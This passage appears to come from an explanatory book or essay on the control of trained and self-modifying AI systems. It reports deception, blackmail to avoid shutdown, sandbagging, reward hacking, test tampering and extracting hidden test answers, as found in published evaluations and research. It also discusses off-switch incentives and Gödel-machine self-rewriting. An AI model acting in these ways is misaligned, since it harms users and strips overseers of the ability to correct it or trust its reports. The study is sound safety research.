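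Samuel's program also learned without labelled moves, so the lack of labels cannot be the only difference. But it could only select and reweight features from the few dozen Samuel had listed. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion weights and no list of features, so any features it used formed during training.

### Rules in, strategy out

Board games show the change most clearly because people can compare the two kinds of program at the same task. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of 2016, still scored positions much as Samuel's program had. It added up hand-written features, such as mobility and king safety, each multiplied by a weight. DeepMind's AlphaZero had no hand-written features. It started with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement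 Learning Algorithm*).

For any position, the network outputs v, the result it predicts, and p, a probability for each possible move. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move, it uses p and v to guide a search through possible continuations, which produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces

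(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part pulls the prediction towards the actual result. The second has the same form as the language model's loss, with the search's preferences in place of the next word.

After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against it, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. While training against itself, AlphaZero independently discovered the 12 openings that human players use most.

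DeepMind's researchers could predict that AlphaZero would make only legal moves, but not which strategies it would adopt. Samuel had also been unable to predict his program's strategies, but he could read what it had learned from a short list of weights, which DeepMind's researchers could not do.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Most of what people want from a language model has no rulebook to determine who won. Developers have usually relied on human experts to write problems and answers, but Yang and colleagues give two reasons for wanting to stop. Expert work is expensive, and once a model is about as good as the experts, their feedback may no longer teach it much. (The second reason should worry anyone who hopes that experts will check the model's work.)

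In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model alternately proposes programming exercises and solves them. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. The solver sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. Python then runs the code to check the answer.

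The proposer earns a reward only for exercises that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. With eight attempts, an exercise that the solver gets right six times earns 0.25, and one it gets right once earns 0.875. The researchers started the process with a single example, a program that returns its input.

After a coding model with 7 billion weights was trained this way, its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best rival, which had trained on 57,000 problems chosen by people, scored 48.6. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every exercise had been about code. "Zero" describes only this extra training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing. In a test on a sister model, training it only to solve exercises,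 and not to invent them, lowered the score by just 1.4 points.

Models began to write step-by-step plans as comments inside their code, which Zhao and colleagues had not asked for but which was harmless and perhaps useful. A version built on Meta's Llama model wrote, while working on an exercise, that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight. The sentence is weak evidence of a goal, because the model was small and had learned from human text, presumably including many stories about hostile machines. It does show a gap in the checking, since Python graded only the models' answers and their reasoning went unchecked.

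Stronger evidence came later, in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). Shao, Ren and colleagues ran safety tests on Absolute Zero models before and after self-training, and every model was less safe afterwards. The coding models, for example, refused fewer requests for risky code. When the researchers repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, they found that safety declined gradually. These tests cannot show whether the same amount of practice on human-written problems would have reduced safety less. The exercises contained nothing about refusing, and someone who looked only at the rising mathematics and coding scores would have missed the change.

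### Who checks the exercises?

People still have a role in this process because they wrote the checks, which matter a great deal. Absolute Zero runs each proposed program twice and discards it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) removed this filter from a similar system. With the filter, the model learned to predict a program's output correctly 67% to 71% of the time, up from about 14%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward they tried.

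One of those rewards scored each answer by how many of 16 attempts agreed with it, so 16 identical wrong answers received the maximum reward. Without the filter, the model's answers soon nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Another reward compared answers with Python's actual output. It also failed without the filter, because the training data filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run, leaving no right answer to learn. With the filter, even the reward for agreement worked well. This is encouraging for control because the filter, which made the difference, is a rule that anyone can read.

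Such a rule is available only where a computer can check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) extends the method to tasks without a checkable answer by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the methods it was compared with got worse after two. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by rules the designers set in advance, such as the assumption that the solver's answer is better than the proposer's. These rules still come from people, but they are guesses about quality, and rerunning them cannot show whether they are right.

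### Are abilities found only after training?

In their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored almost zero on a test of short sums, and the version with 13 billion scored much higher. Even the largest GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had much the same design and 540 billion weights, later scored well above chance.

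Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand tries. At 80% per token, it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. The test score seems to leap even though accuracy per token has improved steadily. Most of the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and his colleagues used smoother measures, though according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real ones might exist.

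Wei and colleagues had already reported that the loss improved in small models even while test scores stayed near chance, but they noted that jumps also appeared in multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get ten tokens right in a row. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) added that the Brier score, one of the smoother measures, can improve even when a model has learned nothing about how the questions relate to the answers.

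Later experiments found real jumps in ability during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of 14 million to 410 million weights, training ten copies of each size from different random starting weights. Some of the smaller copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the copies at the two largest sizes did, but abruptly and at different points in training. A developer who trained the same model twice might therefore get an ability in one run and not in the other.

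The timing of such a jump is sometimes predictable. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models to copy patterns from earlier in a text. A simpler internal mechanism, which looks back at the previous token, always formed first. It appeared about 975 training steps before the copying ability, roughly 15% of the run. Howe then applied the forecasting rule unchanged to new models, and it worked for 19 out of 20. But the method requires an ability already identified and a precursor already understood, and it has been tried only on small models. When Howe built an artificial language in which the precursor was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn to copy. A more elaborate rule avoided these false alarms.

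The dispute over scoring matters less for control than it may seem. A smooth curve helps only people who already know which ability to plot. For dangerous abilities, the all-or-nothing score is often what matters, because a hacking program that is 90% correct usually fails.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview trained to find software flaws?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at attacking software. In an earlier experiment, its predecessor Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a complete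 one by morning.

The company says, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." Carlini and colleagues attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This is believable, although "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training. A model that practises writing and debugging code is practising much of what an attacker does, so it is not very surprising that it gained security skills.

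People had foreseen this kind of ability and expected it to improve. Anthropic had run similar tests on earlier models, and a month before the announcement it wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had tracked such skills since 2023, called the new model a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. People had much less idea that a score near zero would rise to 181 successes in one generation.

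Anthropic learned the size of the jump in abilities by testing the finished model before any general release. It first gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could repair their software. Anthropic controlled the model by testing it and holding it back, but both measures are possible only for abilities that somebody thinks to test.

### Is a trained network harder to understand than a large program?

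People cannot fully understand large hand-written programs either, and Mythos Preview supplied a good example from FFmpeg, a free program that many video services use. In 2003, a programmer added code that records in a table which part of a video frame, or "slice", each block of the picture belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". A change in 2010 turned this into a security flaw. If an attacker makes a frame with enough slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and the program mistakes an empty place for part of the picture. Reviewers and automatic testing tools missed the flaw for 16 years.

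Yet once someone finds the flaw, it can be explained in a paragraph, the program's history shows when each mistake entered, and a programmer can change the faulty rule while leaving the rest alone. The same was true of MCAS and Knight's router. In a trained network, the code that people wrote is mostly for training and for multiplying numbers, so an error in the model's behaviour usually can't be traced to a particular line of code. Papert's cube-sorting computer was somewhat similar, since its instructions never mention cubes, but somebody wrote those instructions with cubes in mind.

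Baherwani and colleagues' work illustrates the difficulty, even for a task as simple as repeating a sequence. They studied a small network that had newly learned this skill and traced the skill to several attention heads working together. Attention heads are components that set how much each earlier token counts when the network predicts the next one.

These systems are also harder to repair, because developers usually modify a network by training it further, which shifts many weights at once and can affect behaviour they didn't mean to change. The Absolute Zero models, for example, got better at mathematics but became less safe.

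### How far has interpretability got?

Interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers can record every number inside the network, change any of them and run it again. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from a model just after it had learned a skill and put them into a copy saved just before, which then showed most of the skill. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the patterns were what the earlier copy lacked.

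*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether human chess concepts could be calculated from the network's internal numbers. Many could, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This is reassuring because it suggests that a system trained without human examples may still organise its task partly as people do. But the method can find only concepts that researchers already have.

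*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) went further and searched for ideas that were missing from human games. It kept only those that could be taught to another AI system, then showed four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four did better on such positions afterwards. So people can sometimes learn things from a network that nobody put into it. But these learners were world-class experts in a game with fixed rules, and the search covered only concepts of a simple mathematical form.

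By late 2026, researchers could explain particular skills in small networks and recover some of the ideas in a chess program. None of these methods produces a list of what a large language model can do, so developers who want to know whether a new model can break into a browser have to test it on that task. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that proposes a mathematical theory of such networks, still describes current practice in AI as "largely inductive and trial-and-error".

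## Can a trained system pursue a goal nobody gave it?

A test can show that a model can break into a browser, but not whether it will use that skill only as its developers intended. That depends on the goals it learned in training, which may differ from the goals anyone meant to give it.

People can give a machine the wrong purpose by writing it down badly, like the victory rules in Wiener's war game. This error, a misspecified objective, can occur in machines that don't learn. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the written goal is correct. Training rewards a system for meeting the goal in the training cases, but many different rules of behaviour may earn the same reward in those cases. The system learns one of them, and people may find out which one only when the rules lead to different behaviour in a new case.

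A system's score on its written goal helps to tell these failures apart. A thermostat in a room with a fire scores very well while the rest of the house is cold. A system with a misgeneralised goal scores badly even on the written goal, because it is competently pursuing a different one.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to play it from the pixels on the screen. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched exactly what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment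 with 100,000 automatically generated levels and 200 million steps of play.

After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same 10 points on every training level, so the reward did not favor either, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than a player who could not see it would have.

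Even "go right" describes only part of what the network had learned. Like many such systems, it had one part that chose the moves and another that estimated how much reward to expect, and whose estimates guided the training. The estimate was highest when the agent stood next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. To test the part that chose the moves, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so no single goal described the whole system.

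Other games gave similar results. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

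Whether a tendency to run right counts as a goal depends on how the term is defined. Langosco and colleagues defined it by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a rule that does not aim at anything. In a small grid world, the goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a program that walked to where its target used to be, but only 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical for anything complicated, but the definition is still useful for questions of control because it depends only on behaviour, not on whether the machine wants anything.

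The problem in CoinRun is also easy to fix. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The 2023 paper's agent came to go for the coin by continuing to learn in the new levels without any reward. But to move the coin during training, someone has to realise that its position might matter. That is obvious in hindsight in CoinRun, but a task as broad as "be a helpful assistant" may have thousands of features that happen to coincide with the goal during training.

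### One bad lesson

Language models can also generalise differently from the same examples. A team led by Chloe Li, in an Anthropic research programme, trained two copies of a model on different documents, then trained both to like the same cheeses, such as cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. One set of documents explained these tastes by pro-American values, and the other by affordability. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the first copy then took pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

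Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues had already found a more alarming case in 2025. They fine-tuned a well-behaved model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case computer code with security holes. The model then behaved badly on questions that had nothing to do with code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines, recommended theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers had not expected this and called it emergent misalignment.

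The effect occurs in more than one model and with training data other than code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that other groups have produced the same effect with bad medical advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in model families from three companies. One of the smallest add-ons that engineers use to modify a model's weights was enough to produce the effect.

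A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for this outcome by varying the pace of training, but found no run that fitted the narrow examples equally well and did less damage elsewhere. This suggests that a model that has already learned from human text learns to behave badly in general more easily than it learns to behave badly only on the narrow task. The damage varied across test questions, and the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

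Developers rarely train a model on sabotaged code deliberately, but they use reinforcement learning on a huge scale, and it can teach a model bad lessons without anyone choosing the examples.

### Working for the grader

In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the reward usually comes from an automatic grader that runs tests on the model's code. A model can earn the reward by doing what the developers intended, or by working out what the grader will accept and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking. As long as the grader accepts only what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically.

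The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on about 9,000 invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these documents, the grader preferred one of two equally correct code styles, for example single over double quotation marks, and another party, such as the users, preferred the other. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers checked whose preference the code followed. Capable models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is partly why the researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of stating them in the task.

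They applied this method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. The balance among the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law) changed much less.

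In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep its word or break it to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the job by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
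| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly ended the lying. The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning had already taught the model to act as though finishing was what counted. In one hand-picked transcript, the model recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader only ran tests on the code, and decided to make the promise and break it.

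The method also gave sensible results where the researchers knew what to expect. It mostly identified the right party in models deliberately trained to please graders, users or leadership, although the user-pleasing model often still leaned towards the grader. It also picked out a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until it cheated by editing the tests. On one feature of coding style, this model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

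It is unclear how common reward-seeking is. The rise during training comes from a single run of one model family, and the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their method reliable, and they warned that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

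Reward-seeking may also be limited to certain kinds of task. Astral Codex Ten describes work from August 2026 in which Anthropic's Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated readily on graded tasks. Elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it stopped refusing when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Training on insecure code had affected a model's answers to almost everything, whereas this training affected its behavior on tasks that appeared to be graded.

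Training could correct an agent that always went right, because it lost points when the coin moved. A reward-seeker that guesses the grader's standard correctly loses no points, however varied the tasks, so training has no error to correct. This also makes the two failures harder to tell apart. A model that breaks a promise to please a careless grader scores well, as happens with a misspecified objective. Yet no developer wrote "please the grader" as the goal, and the o3 models applied the habit to preferences they had learned only from invented documents.

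### How training spreads a habit it does not reward

A habit can spread through training merely because it tends to accompany success. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts at a task, and these attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share that involves the grader becomes

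(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%.

The reward depends only on success, but the habit has gained seven percentage points. Evolutionary biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. Here that is 0.032/0.44, or 0.073, the same seven points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to follow traits through reinforcement learning in small language models. In a simulation with one unchanging reward, traits became more common if they went along with good actions and rarer if they went along with bad ones.

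Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, offers a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of its symptoms.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To see how this could happen, suppose training has ten rounds, each with a different kind of task. Reasoning about the grader helps in all ten, so at the rate used above its share grows from 20% to about 94%. A trick that works on only one kind of task helps in only one round, so even if it doubles the success rate there, from 40% to 80%, its share rises from 20% to just 33%. In the toy model,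 the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win.

Varied training therefore removes any rule that fails on some of the tasks, such as always going right, but strengthens any rule that succeeds on all of them. The rules that succeed may include both doing what the developers want and pleasing the grader.

### What improved Claude's behaviour

Some bad behaviour does not come from the reward. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional scenarios. In one, an AI agent learned from company emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models, including Claude, blackmailed him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated the cause and tried several remedies.

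Researchers concluded that training had mostly not rewarded such behaviour. Claude's safety training had been almost entirely ordinary conversations, without the software tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar role, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one scenario, it misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

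The obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, worked poorly. The next table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
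| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

The conversations where users asked for advice were quite unlike the test, because the AI had no decision of its own to make. Their success is therefore better evidence of a general improvement. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each draft to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this revision, the rate was 19%.

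In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the texts were not about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. Li's team saw a similar effect in two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which were trained on documents explaining their intended values and then on examples of good behaviour. Misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% in one and from 68% to 5% in the other, The Decoder reports, but the team did not test whether the gains would survive reinforcement learning.

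Training on near-copies of the test could also lower misbehaviour on the test without improving the results of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. Teaching Claude reasons helped where training had left a gap, but developers still have to fix a grader that rewards cheating.

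### Do the laboratory set-ups provoke these results?

One reasonable objection is that researchers went looking for most of this behaviour. They trained one model on sabotaged code, taught another false facts about its grader, and put Claude in a contrived plot involving a shutdown and an affair. The o3 versions had no safety training, so they were not the product the public used. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model may treat the blackmail scenario as the start of a thriller. If so, it may be continuing a familiar story instead of trying to survive.

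The objection is right about the percentages, since a blackmail rate of 65% in one invented office is almost no guide to how often an ordinary user will encounter blackmail. It is less persuasive about the danger. An agent with access to real email that blackmails someone because the situation resembles a thriller does the same harm as one that follows a settled plan. The experiments are also meant to find out what training can produce, much as Boeing's engineers fed false sensor readings to the repaired MCAS to test it.

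Similar behaviour has appeared when nobody was trying to provoke it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, which tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Misaligned!*, a newsletter post, quotes Apollo's report that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, sometimes reasoned about how its actions might become training data and change its later behaviour. This happened in one or two of every thousand runs, on standard tests that did not mention training.

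These cases also come from tests, though not ones designed to elicit a particular wrong goal. The cases are good evidence that training can produce such behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how often it occurs in everyday use.

### Would such a system accept correction?

A wrong goal is much less dangerous if people can switch the system off when they notice it. Russell worried that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, shows when a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

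In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot is supposed to maximise the person's benefit but does not know exactly what that is. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to its plan being worth +10 to the person and 0.2 to its being worth −20.

- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
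- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits for a person who judges correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one does not, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is better than acting by 4, the expected loss that the person prevents. The robot gains from having an off switch because it learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

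The result weakens when people make mistakes. If the person judges correctly with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), or 12q − 4. This exceeds 4 only if q is more than two thirds. The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the person has to be:

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Accuracy above which waiting is better |
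| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

Sometimes a robot should ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can be confident and wrong. If it puts the chance that its plan is good at 0.99 when the true chance is 0.80, it will overrule a person who is right 90% of the time. The person's average payoff is then 4, instead of the 6.8 they would have received if the robot had waited. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also highlights the combination of a certain robot and an irrational human. Another worry is that a robot will learn so much about people's preferences that it sees nothing more to gain by asking. The website Arbital calls this the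 problem of fully updated deference, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites it.

An even bigger assumption in the game is that the robot's goal is the person's benefit. That goal would make a machine safe to correct, but nobody knows how to make sure that training a large neural network produces it. Training did not even teach the CoinRun agent to value a coin. If a machine's goal is to reach the right-hand end of the level, uncertainty about what people want gives it no reason to wait. A system that seeks reward might accept correction only as long as it expects a grader to reward it for doing so.

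Today's language models do not explicitly calculate whether to allow a shutdown, so their response depends largely on what training has made likely. After training on the advice conversations, a model in the blackmail scenario reasoned that its replacement was a legitimate company decision and that it should comply. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing in the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say this does not guarantee the same behavior in other situations.

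Developers can also correct a model by retraining it, which may become harder if good behaviour becomes more durable. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes a model that OpenAI rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating. After later training on harmful examples, its alignment score fell by 0.26 points less than a comparison model's, averaged over three broad tests, according to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026).

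Such resistance is welcome if the traits are right, particularly in a system that will go on changing itself. But the comparison model had not gone through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that a large amount of such training might entrench behaviour more generally. If so, it could entrench reward-seeking as well as honesty. The Decoder reports that the model still followed helpful instructions as readily as before, but that does not show whether its developers could retrain it if one of the entrenched traits turned out to be a mistake.

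## What changes when a system can rewrite itself?

When developers retrain a model, they choose the change and can test the new version before anyone relies on it. A self-modifying system makes lasting changes to itself, sometimes long after testing has ended. That makes it much harder to answer the third control question, whether the running system is the same as the one that was tested.

Knight Capital's router had also stopped matching its tests, but people had made the changes and left records of them. An adaptive controller changes only a few numbers. A system that edits its own program can change which tools it has, what it stores in memory and, in some designs, how it searches for its next change.

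### One round of self-modification

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle. Suppose an AI agent fixes bugs in software. It reads the records of its failed attempts and finds that it often damages long files, because its editing tool can only overwrite a whole file. It adds a tool to its own program that can replace a single passage. The new version attempts a set of test problems. If the results are good enough, the system keeps the new version, and a later round can start from it.

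The most important step for control is deciding whether a change is an improvement. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted its output and removed the rules that led nowhere. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber automated part of this judgement with the "success-story algorithm", which undid earlier self-modifications if they had not led to a lasting speed-up in reward.

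### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) later proposed a much stricter standard with a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. One part of its program works on the task and another searches for proofs. The program also contains a utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is, and axioms describing the machine's hardware, its own code and whatever is known about its surroundings. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. Once it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

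When the machine compares a rewrite with leaving the program alone, the second option includes everything its proof searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. One possible rewrite would double that rate but delete the proof searcher, giving about 2,000 points in all. If the unchanged machine would find a rewrite after 100 hours that triples its rate, it would earn 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800 points. There is then no valid proof that the first rewrite is better, so the machine does not make it. A proof in favour of a rewrite also takes account of all the later changes that the rewrite would lead to, which no test of a finished version can do.

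The drawback is that the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so some useful rewrites will always be out of reach. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers routinely improve things without proofs by testing changes.

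The Gödel machine guards against drifting from its purpose by replacing its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. This rule also protects a wrong purpose. If the owner of Wiener's bottle factory had given such a machine the goal of maximum productivity, each rewrite would have come with a proof that it made more bottles. Schmidhuber also pointed out that in some environments the machine would gain the most by deleting most of its own software, including the proof searcher. Like the stability proofs for adaptive controllers, its proofs depend on the accuracy of axioms about the real world, which engineers have to write.

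### Changing after a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the requirement to prove that a change will help, because they considered such a proof impossible in practice. Even a simple change, such as giving an agent a tool for running tests, may help one model and confuse another, depending on how each was trained. Their system instead tries out each change on programming problems.

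The system started with a single agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The model's weights were frozen, so the system could edit only the scaffold, the code around the model. In each round it chose a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined the logs of its own test results, proposed one new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. The new version attempted 10 problems to show that it could still edit code, then 50 more. The strongest versions attempted another 140.

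The archive kept every version that still ran and could edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents. Keeping these weaker versions mattered. Two of them were ancestors of the best agent, and a comparison run that always built on the latest version did much worse.

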